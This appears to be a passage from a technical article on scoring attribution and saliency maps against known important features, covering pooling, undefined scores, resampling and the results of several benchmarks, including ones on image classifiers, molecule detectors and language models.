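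Some evaluators instead check whether the map looks different after randomisation, so the result depends on how they define "different". *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) passes a method if its maps before and after randomisation are less similar than its maps for two random images. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM passed, although Adebayo and colleagues had found both to be insensitive to the weights. If the benchmark has labels, scoring the untrained network's maps with the same metric and reporting the difference from the trained network's score is simpler.

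Untrained networks tend to be a stronger baseline than noise, but not always by much. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) used a deletion test, which removes the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and records how the model's output changes. Maps from a fully randomised network did only slightly better than random noise.

A correct method may score no better than an edge filter if the class depends on the outline of a bright shape on a plain background, because a correct map and an edge map will then look alike. To distinguish them, the benchmark needs images in which the important features are no more conspicuous than the rest.

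### Averaging per image or pooling all the features

There are two ways to get from many maps to one number. An evaluator can score each map and average the scores, as Matuszek and colleagues do for their molecules, or pool the features of all the inputs into one long list and compute the score once. Pooling gives more weight to inputs with many important features, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose two images have 1,000 features each, of which ten are important in the first and 250 in the second. Two methods have these hits when k equals the number of important features:

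| Method | First image | Second image | Average of the two precisions | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 of 10 | 150 of 250 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Q | 2 of 10 | 200 of 250 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Method P scores higher on average, but Method Q scores higher after pooling because 250 of the 260 important features are in the second image. The pooled score would mislead anyone interested in cases with few important features.

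Pooling is worse for the ROC area because it also compares features from different images. The pooled list has 260 × 1,740 = 452,400 pairs of important and unimportant features, and more than half combine an important feature from the second image with an unimportant one from the first. A method that scores every feature 0 in the first image and 1 in the second would rank all of these pairs correctly. Each map is then flat and has an area of 0.5, but the pooled area is 0.77.

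A method can rank the features within each image perfectly but give the first image much higher scores, so that even its unimportant features outscore everything in the second. The method's average area is then 1, but its pooled area is 0.45, far below that of the flat maps. Converting the scores to ranks within each image before pooling raises the pooled area to 0.94. It remains below 1 because the 250th-ranked feature of the second image is important, while the 11th-ranked feature of the first is not.

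Pooled average precision may also favour images with large objects, much as it favoured the group with more positives in McDermott and colleagues' simulations.

Pooling makes sense when one threshold will apply to every input, as in a program that highlights every pixel scoring above 0.5, because comparisons between images then matter to the user. Otherwise, the per-input average is the better default. However, it gives an image with one important feature the same weight as an image with 250, although the score for the image with one is far noisier. Reporting separate averages for small, medium and large sets of important features shows whether this affects the result.

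### Inputs without a valid score

The ROC area is undefined when all or none of an input's features are important, but programs often return a value instead of reporting an error. In both cases, xaitimesynth returns 0.5 for the ROC area. For the precision-recall area, it returns 0 if no features are important and 1 if all are.

These substitutes can distort an average badly. The package scores each channel of a time series separately and, by default, averages over all of them. If only one of five channels contains a planted pattern, a perfect map averages (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6 on the ROC area and (1 + 4 × 0)/5 = 0.2 on the precision-recall area. The evaluator can avoid this by passing only the channels that contain the pattern.

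It is better to leave inputs with no important features out of the average and report how many there were. They are still worth testing separately, for example with Matuszek and colleagues' check for flat maps, because a method that highlights something in every image will mislead people most when there is nothing to find.

If the map is blank for an input that does have important features, the method has failed, and the input should stay in the average with the score the metric gives when all features tie.

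Papers should also report whether inputs were selected by the model's predictions. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues scored only images that all the relevant classifiers had labelled correctly. This keeps the comparison fair, because every method explains the same images, but the scores apply only to the easier part of the test set.

### Resampling images and trained models

*Pointwise sampling uncertainties on the Precision-Recall curve* lists data sampling, a model's initial parameter values and labelling as sources of uncertainty, and notes that data science reports typically omit them. Estimating uncertainty for attribution maps starts with choosing the unit of data. A test on 500 images of 4,096 pixels each involves about two million pixels, but neighbouring pixels are correlated, so an interval that treated them as independent would be far too narrow.

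It is better to resample whole images than individual pixels. In a bootstrap, the evaluator draws 500 images at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their scores. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the confidence interval. Because each image keeps its whole map, correlations between its pixels don't distort the interval. Frames from one video or slides from one patient should also be drawn together, since they are correlated too.

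Training adds a second source of variation, since two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can give different maps. If M models each explain the same n images, the standard error of the average is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the average score has a standard deviation of 0.05 between models and 0.1 between images. With five models and 500 images, the standard error is 0.023. Using 5,000 images would reduce it only to 0.022, whereas using 25 models with the original 500 images would reduce it to 0.011. An evaluator with one trained network can estimate how well a method explains that network, but has no basis for generalizing to other networks of that type.

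The bootstrap should therefore resample models as well as images. *XAI-TRIS* trained five models for each setting, and the watermark study used 25, with five random starting points for each of five random data splits. With only five models, the bootstrap underestimates the standard error due to variation between models by about 11% on average, so each model's result is worth showing too.

To compare two methods, the evaluator should compute the difference between their scores on each image and model, then resample the differences. Hard images lower both scores, and taking differences removes most of that shared variation. Reporting the size of the difference also helps, because a large test set can make a trivial difference statistically significant. In the watermark study, for example, the slight effect of training on informative watermarks had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ for every method.

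### Reporting checklist

- The number of inputs, the number of features in each, and the median and range of the number of important ones.
- How many inputs the evaluator left out, and why.
- How the program treats signs, ties and undefined scores, and how it joins the points of a curve.
- The average and the 95th percentile for random maps, computed with the same program on the same labels.
- Results for an edge filter, the raw input and an untrained copy of the network.
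- The average of the per-input scores, with a pooled score only if one threshold will serve every input.
- The number of trained models, the result for each, and an interval from resampling both inputs and models.
- Differences between methods on the same inputs, with their intervals.

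## What benchmark studies have found with these scores

Maps A, B and C are defined so that their ranking changes with the score. Real attribution methods may differ so much in quality that any sensible score ranks them in the same order. Few benchmarks report enough scores to check this, and in most of them far more than 1% of the features are important.

### Linear images with a distractor

Wilming and colleagues list several synthetic tests of attribution methods from 2018 to 2020, and object that none gave a formal definition of importance based on the data. Their own benchmark, first published in 2022, uses such a definition. Each 8-by-8-pixel image is the sum of three layers. The signal layer has blobs in the upper left and lower left corners, and both change sign with the class. The distractor layer has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength varies at random. The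 third layer is correlated noise. The upper right pixels are suppressors because they carry the distractor without the signal.

Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the lowest strength, the images contained no signal, and no method's ROC area differed significantly from 0.5. At the highest, the classifiers were almost always right, but the median ROC area reached only about 0.6 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, and for two permutation methods, which shuffle a feature's values and measure how much worse the classifier gets. SHAP, which divides the output among the features using a formula from game theory, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did moderately well. The linear activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1 on both the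 ROC area and PREC90.

The best-scoring methods had an advantage. The linear activation pattern scores each pixel by its covariance with the classifier's output. For an accurate classifier, that is nearly the pixel's covariance with the class, and the labels mark exactly the pixels where this covariance isn't zero. Its success therefore mostly confirms that the method and the labels define importance in nearly the same way. The failures are more informative. LRP and both permutation methods gave the upper right corner, which contains no signal, more importance than the lower left, which contains signal and no distractor.

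The methods ranked similarly here on the ROC area and PREC90, and the results with average precision were also similar. The main difference was that methods with sparse maps, such as the permutation methods, were closer to the rest on PREC90 than on the ROC area, which penalises missed features more.

The scores disagreed more when Wilming and colleagues removed the lower left blob, so that only eight of the 64 pixels were important. The main experiment probably had about 16 important pixels, since its signal had two blobs. For the methods that suppressors mislead, PREC90 and average precision fell more than the ROC area. Wilming and colleagues attribute this to an upward bias in the ROC area when few features are important.

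A small calculation suggests a more specific reason. Suppose that in both experiments a method ranks eight suppressor pixels first, then all the important pixels, then everything else:

| | 16 important pixels | 8 important pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Average precision | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Average precision of a random ranking | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The ROC area rises even though the method makes the same mistake both times, because the eight pixels in the lower left corner now count as unimportant and rank low, like the easy background pixels added to Map A. Average precision falls, partly because fewer hits follow the same eight false alarms and partly because its chance level is lower. Corrected for chance, it falls only from 0.25 to 0.19. In the actual experiment, however, the ROC areas fell somewhat, which makes sense because the classifiers had to rely more heavily on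 the suppressors.

The pattern-based methods still led on average precision in this harder version. Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, reached a high ROC area at the strongest signal but was not among the leaders on average precision, so it would have looked better if judged by ROC area alone.

Another weakness of this benchmark is that the important pixels are the same in every image, so a method can do well by returning one fixed map. The maps that PatternNet and PatternAttribution returned for single images scored best, but Wilming and colleagues noticed that they looked much like the average map and hardly reflected the individual image.

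### Sixteen methods and an edge filter

Clark and colleagues addressed that weakness in *XAI-TRIS* by moving the shapes around in one of four tasks. In two others, the T and the L have fixed positions, and the model has to identify which one is present. In the fourth, both shapes appear in every image, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign or opposite signs. Each task has three backgrounds: white noise, photographs and the smoothed noise that creates suppressors around a shape.

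Prevalence differs between the tasks. Before blurring, the two fixed shapes cover 12.5% of the image and the moving shape covers 1.6%. Blurring adds a rim about two pixels wide that also counts as important, which raises the shares to roughly 20% and 4%.

Clark and colleagues trained linear classifiers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, and computed importance maps with 16 methods. No method scored best in every case. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace edge filter beat nearly all of them on the transport score and mass accuracy in two tasks, the moving shape and the pair of shapes. It had the best scores of all for the fully connected network on the moving shape task.

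On top-k precision, most methods beat the filter and the other model-independent baselines in most combinations of task and network. The overall impression of the methods therefore depends on the score. An invented example with 160 important pixels out of 4,096 shows how this can happen:

| Map | Top-k precision | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All attribution on 100 important pixels along the shape's edge | 0.63 | 1 |
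| 1 on every important pixel, 0.05 on every other pixel | 1 | 0.45 |

The first map resembles the output of an edge filter on a smooth background, where brightness changes abruptly only around the shape. It loses top-k precision because it leaves the inside of the shape blank. The second map ranks every pixel correctly, but its faint background adds up to more than half the total attribution. That background would also lower its transport score.

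The filter's success depended on how visible the shapes were. Clark and colleagues set the strength of the shape in each task so that the classifiers reached at least 80% accuracy. On smoothed backgrounds, the shape made up 37.5% of the mixture in the moving task and 2% in the simplest fixed task. They advise taking the results for the moving shape "with a pinch of salt" because the shapes were so prominent. In their 2026 watermark experiments, a visible mark likewise raised an area's score, even in networks trained without watermarks.

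Other comparisons depended less on which score was used. Smoothed backgrounds lowered both the transport score and mass accuracy in most cases, as expected if suppressors attract attribution. For the moving shape on smoothed noise, both kinds of network classified at least 99.5% of the test images correctly, but their maps were very different. The convolutional network's maps scored better on both measures, by a wider margin on mass accuracy.

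PatternNet and PatternAttribution did worse once the shapes moved. They tended to return both shapes regardless of what the image contained, which is correct only when both are always important. They did best in the task where every image contained both shapes. This supports the suspicion that the fixed positions in the linear benchmark had helped them.

### Planted patterns against deletion tests

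Evaluators usually rely on deletion tests when they have no labels. Baer and colleagues checked whether these tests agree with scores based on labels. They built eight datasets by placing one of four patterns in noise: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. The two classes differed in the pattern's height in half of the datasets and in its length in the other half. They trained two kinds of network on each dataset and computed maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which hides parts of the input.

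Baer and colleagues scored each map with the precision-recall area, normalised for prevalence, and with a degradation score. To compute the degradation score, they replaced time steps one by one, once starting with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked, and averaged the difference in predicted probability between the two runs. A positive score means that the probability fell more when the highest-ranked steps were replaced first.

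The precision-recall area was higher for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score was higher for the other class in six of the eight. For example, these are the results for occlusion on one of the networks, when the classes differed in the height of a sine wave and zeros replaced the deleted steps:

| Class | Normalised precision-recall area | Degradation score |
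|---|---|---|
| Low wave | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| High wave | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Occlusion appears to explain the high wave better when scored with the labels, but worse when scored without them. For individual series, the two scores were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation, averaged within each dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

Where the scores disagree, the labels may be wrong. Baer and colleagues suggest that when the feature is a raised level, the methods focus on the points where the level jumps. A network may need only those points, but the labels mark the whole stretch, so a correct explanation of such a network would score poorly. For example, if 60 of 150 steps are labelled important, a map that ranks ten steps near the jumps first and orders the rest at random has a normalised area of just under 0.3. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because the scores also conflicted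 for sine waves, which have no comparable jumps.

These datasets are far from sparse, with a prevalence of 20% or 40%, and Baer and colleagues did not report the ROC area. Their results provide evidence about labels and deletion but do not show how the two curve areas compare.

### Fourteen networks with known rules

Matuszek and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the ROC area and average precision, testing seven methods on their hand-built molecule detectors. For each of the 14 motifs, they used up to 10,000 molecules containing it, or up to 100 for the two slowest methods, Shapley value sampling and SubgraphX. The average share of important atoms ranged from 14% to 68% across motifs.

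They built each detector in two versions that give the same answers but compute the last step differently. In the "maximum" version, the output is the largest activation at any atom. In the "capped" version, a smooth formula for "at least one atom is active" keeps the output at or below 1. These are the averages over all motifs:

| Method | ROC area, maximum | Average precision, maximum | ROC area, capped | Average precision, capped |
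|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Plain gradients | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.500 | 0.343 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Input times gradient | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.500 | 0.343 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.816 | 0.894 | 0.812 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.402 | 0.536 | 0.404 |

The methods rank in the same order on both scores overall, but the order can reverse for single motifs. For one motif in the maximum version, SubgraphX scores higher than integrated gradients on the ROC area, 0.874 to 0.870, and lower on average precision, 0.814 to 0.837. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error for SubgraphX, so neither is good evidence of a real difference.

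The network's last step affected the results far more than the choice of score did. Scores for plain gradients fell from near the top to 0.5 when the formula for that step changed, although the network's answers stayed the same. In the capped version, the output is already at its limit when the motif is present, so a small change in any atom has no effect and every gradient is zero. In the maximum version, when a molecule has several copies of a motif, the gradient reaches only one copy and the atoms of the others score zero.

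The choice of score does affect comparisons between motifs. In the maximum version, SubgraphX had nearly the same ROC area for two motifs with very different prevalences:

| Motif | Average share of important atoms | ROC area | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nitrogen with three methyl groups | 0.136 | 0.905 | 0.720 |
| A long chain with two nitrogens | 0.678 | 0.916 | 0.929 |

SubgraphX's average precision is 0.21 higher for the long chain, but rescaling for prevalence narrows the gap to about 0.10 (0.68 versus 0.78). Only 24 molecules contain the long chain, so even the smaller gap is uncertain.

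GNNExplainer scored exactly 0.5 on 13 motifs in the capped version and 1 on the other, so its average of 0.536 misleadingly suggests a method slightly better than chance. Those 13 areas have a standard error of zero, and the average precision equals the prevalence each time. Scores from random rankings would vary from molecule to molecule, so the method almost certainly returned maps in which every atom had the same importance. Such maps also pass the benchmark's test on molecules without the motif, which requires only that no atom stand out, so GNNExplainer's perfect result on that test is no evidence in its favour.

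Frequent small errors can also occur alongside a high average. For one motif in the capped version, integrated gradients had an average ROC area of 0.992 but misordered atoms in about 15% of molecules. Matuszek and colleagues then built another detector for the aldehyde motif (a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, plus one neighbour). It gives the same answers as the original but passes redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. On this detector, integrated gradients still averaged 0.97 but ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules. The motif has three atoms, and the molecules that contain it have about 20 on average. A molecule of that size has 51 pairs of one important and one unimportant atom, so an area of 0.97 means that only one or two pairs are in the wrong order.

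Because they had set the weights themselves, Matuszek and colleagues could trace one of these errors step by step. Along its path from a blank input, integrated gradients multiplies the whole input by a factor α that rises from 0 to 1. One unit in the network detects nitrogen atoms with four carbon neighbours. Each neighbour contributes α³, because the method scales both atoms and the bond between them, and the unit's activation is

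$$\max(0,\; 4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

This becomes positive when α exceeds about 0.91. Above that value, raising any of the four carbons raises the activation, so all four can receive credit, even though one isn't part of the motif. Without that carbon, another unit would detect a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours, and the network's output would be the same. In one molecule, the extra carbon still scored higher than two atoms of the motif.

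In Matuszek and colleagues' main results, a method passes a motif only if its ROC area is 1 for every molecule. Integrated gradients passed 11 of the 14 motifs in the capped version. In their view, an area of 1 still doesn't make a method perfect, because the area ignores the margin between the scores. They also advise against using *WOMBAT* as a leaderboard. The detectors show that an error can happen and why, but not how often it happens in ordinary trained networks.

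### Finding the answer in a passage

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, gave Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, 350 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The passages averaged 169 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The important set was the answer's tokens in the passage, and the main score was average precision.

Their own method, MACS, takes the strongest attention weight from the newest position to each input token in every layer and multiplies these weights across layers. A token scores highly only if it receives strong attention in every layer. Lan and colleagues compared MACS with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for language models, with AtMan, which suppresses attention to tokens and records the effect, and with Attention Rollout, which multiplies whole tables of attention weights.

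They also ran two deletion tests, hiding tokens from the model in order of their scores. Each test compares hiding the least influential tokens first with hiding the most influential first. One measures how much the generated text still overlaps with the original, and higher values are better. The other uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. More negative values are better on this test.

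| Method | Average precision | Deletion, text overlap | Deletion, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.601 ± 0.03 | 0.315 ± 0.02 | −0.118 ± 0.01 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 ± 0.03 | 0.323 ± 0.02 | −0.126 ± 0.01 |
| AtMan | 0.315 ± 0.03 | 0.055 ± 0.02 | −0.021 ± 0.01 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.147 ± 0.02 | 0.082 ± 0.02 | −0.039 ± 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.113 ± 0.01 | −0.006 ± 0.01 | 0.003 ± 0.01 |

The ± values are 95% intervals. MACS leads on average precision and AttnLRP on both deletion tests, but their intervals overlap on all three measures, so it's unclear from these data which is better. The metrics disagree more clearly in the lower half of the table, where AtMan has more than twice the average precision of Attention Rollout, with intervals far apart, but does no better on the deletion tests. As in Baer and colleagues' time series, a method can be much better at finding the labelled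 features without being better at finding the features whose removal changes the output.

The average precisions are also higher than a user would see. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and a method can return a new map at every step. Lan and colleagues scored every map and kept the best one for each question, because a method may highlight the answer most clearly at one particular step. A user without the labels couldn't tell which map was best. In 97.7% of cases, the best MACS map came before the model had begun to write the answer itself. Looking at the early maps might therefore help users, but the experiment didn't test this.

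Choosing the best of many maps raises the chance level too. If three of 169 tokens are important, a single random ranking has an average precision of about 0.045, but the random scores in the table reach 0.113. Part of that difference may come from the labels. The formula in the paper's appendix counts a token as important if it occurs in the answer. Taken literally, this makes every "the" in the passage important when the answer is "the Normans", which would raise the prevalence and penalise a method that highlights only the correct "the".

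Lan and colleagues also used average precision on these questions to compare variants of MACS. Averaging the attention within each layer instead of taking the maximum lowered average precision from 0.601 to 0.570, and removing the minimum value that keeps a token's score from dropping to zero too early lowered it to 0.546. Changing the size of that minimum had little effect. Since they compared the variants on the same data they used to compare MACS with other methods, the table may slightly favor MACS.

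### Features inside a language model

The features in a benchmark can also be internal to a model rather than parts of its input. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any one time. Researchers use it because single features often correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the prediction.

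To create an important set, they edited sentences in two ways. They deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, or added an emotional clause to a neutral one. The features whose activation changed were important, and randomly chosen features served as the unimportant ones. They also switched features off one at a time and measured how the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed, then correlated these effects with the attribution scores:

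| Edit | Scores | ROC area | Correlation with the effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word removed | SHAP for the sentence | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| Word removed | SHAP averaged over many sentences | 0.509 | 0.163 |
| Word removed | Probe weights | 0.503 | −0.099 |
| Clause inserted | SHAP for the sentence | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Clause inserted | SHAP averaged over many sentences | 0.792 | 0.458 |
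| Clause inserted | Probe weights | 0.610 | 0.167 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. They suspect that deleting a word shifts many features slightly, so no single one stands out. A simpler explanation may be how SHAP calculates scores. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation. If the deletion has switched a feature off, its score is the same as in any other sentence where it is off. The scores for the edited sentence then can't show which features were active before the edit, so an area near 0.5 would not be surprising.

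SHAP averaged over 2,000 other sentences also had an ROC area of 0.792, although its scores are identical for every edited sentence. Knowing which features usually matter for film reviews was therefore enough to reach that area. Scoring each sentence individually may still have an advantage that the ROC area doesn't show, because those scores correlated somewhat better with the effect of switching features off (0.536, compared with 0.458 for the averaged scores).

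The area also depends on which unimportant features are chosen, as in the eye-tracking research. Xie and Al-Moubayed noted that choosing the features with the highest average SHAP scores would push the area for those scores towards zero, so they drew the unimportant features at random. SHAP measures contributions against a set of reference activations, and they avoided using the original sentence as the reference because the scores would then have followed the changes almost by definition, which would have inflated the area.

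If the random features are typical of all 32,768, an ROC area of 0.792 means that an average of about 6,800 unchanged features would rank ahead of a changed one, counting ties as half. A researcher who inspects the top twenty features might find several changed ones or none, and the ROC area can't distinguish these cases. Average precision or top-k precision over the full list would distinguish them.

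Xie and Al-Moubayed's wider results also depend on what they measured. On unedited reviews, they compared SHAP scores for single sentences with averaged ones, using a small neural network as the probe and only the features active in each sentence. The averaged scores matched the size of the causal effects better, with a rank correlation of 0.37 against 0.08. When the direction of the effect counted too, the correlation was −0.44 for the averaged scores and 0.09 for the single-sentence scores. Agreement between attribution methods was a poor guide to either result. SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but across all 116 features that the probe used, none had a correlation above 0.28 with the size of the effects.
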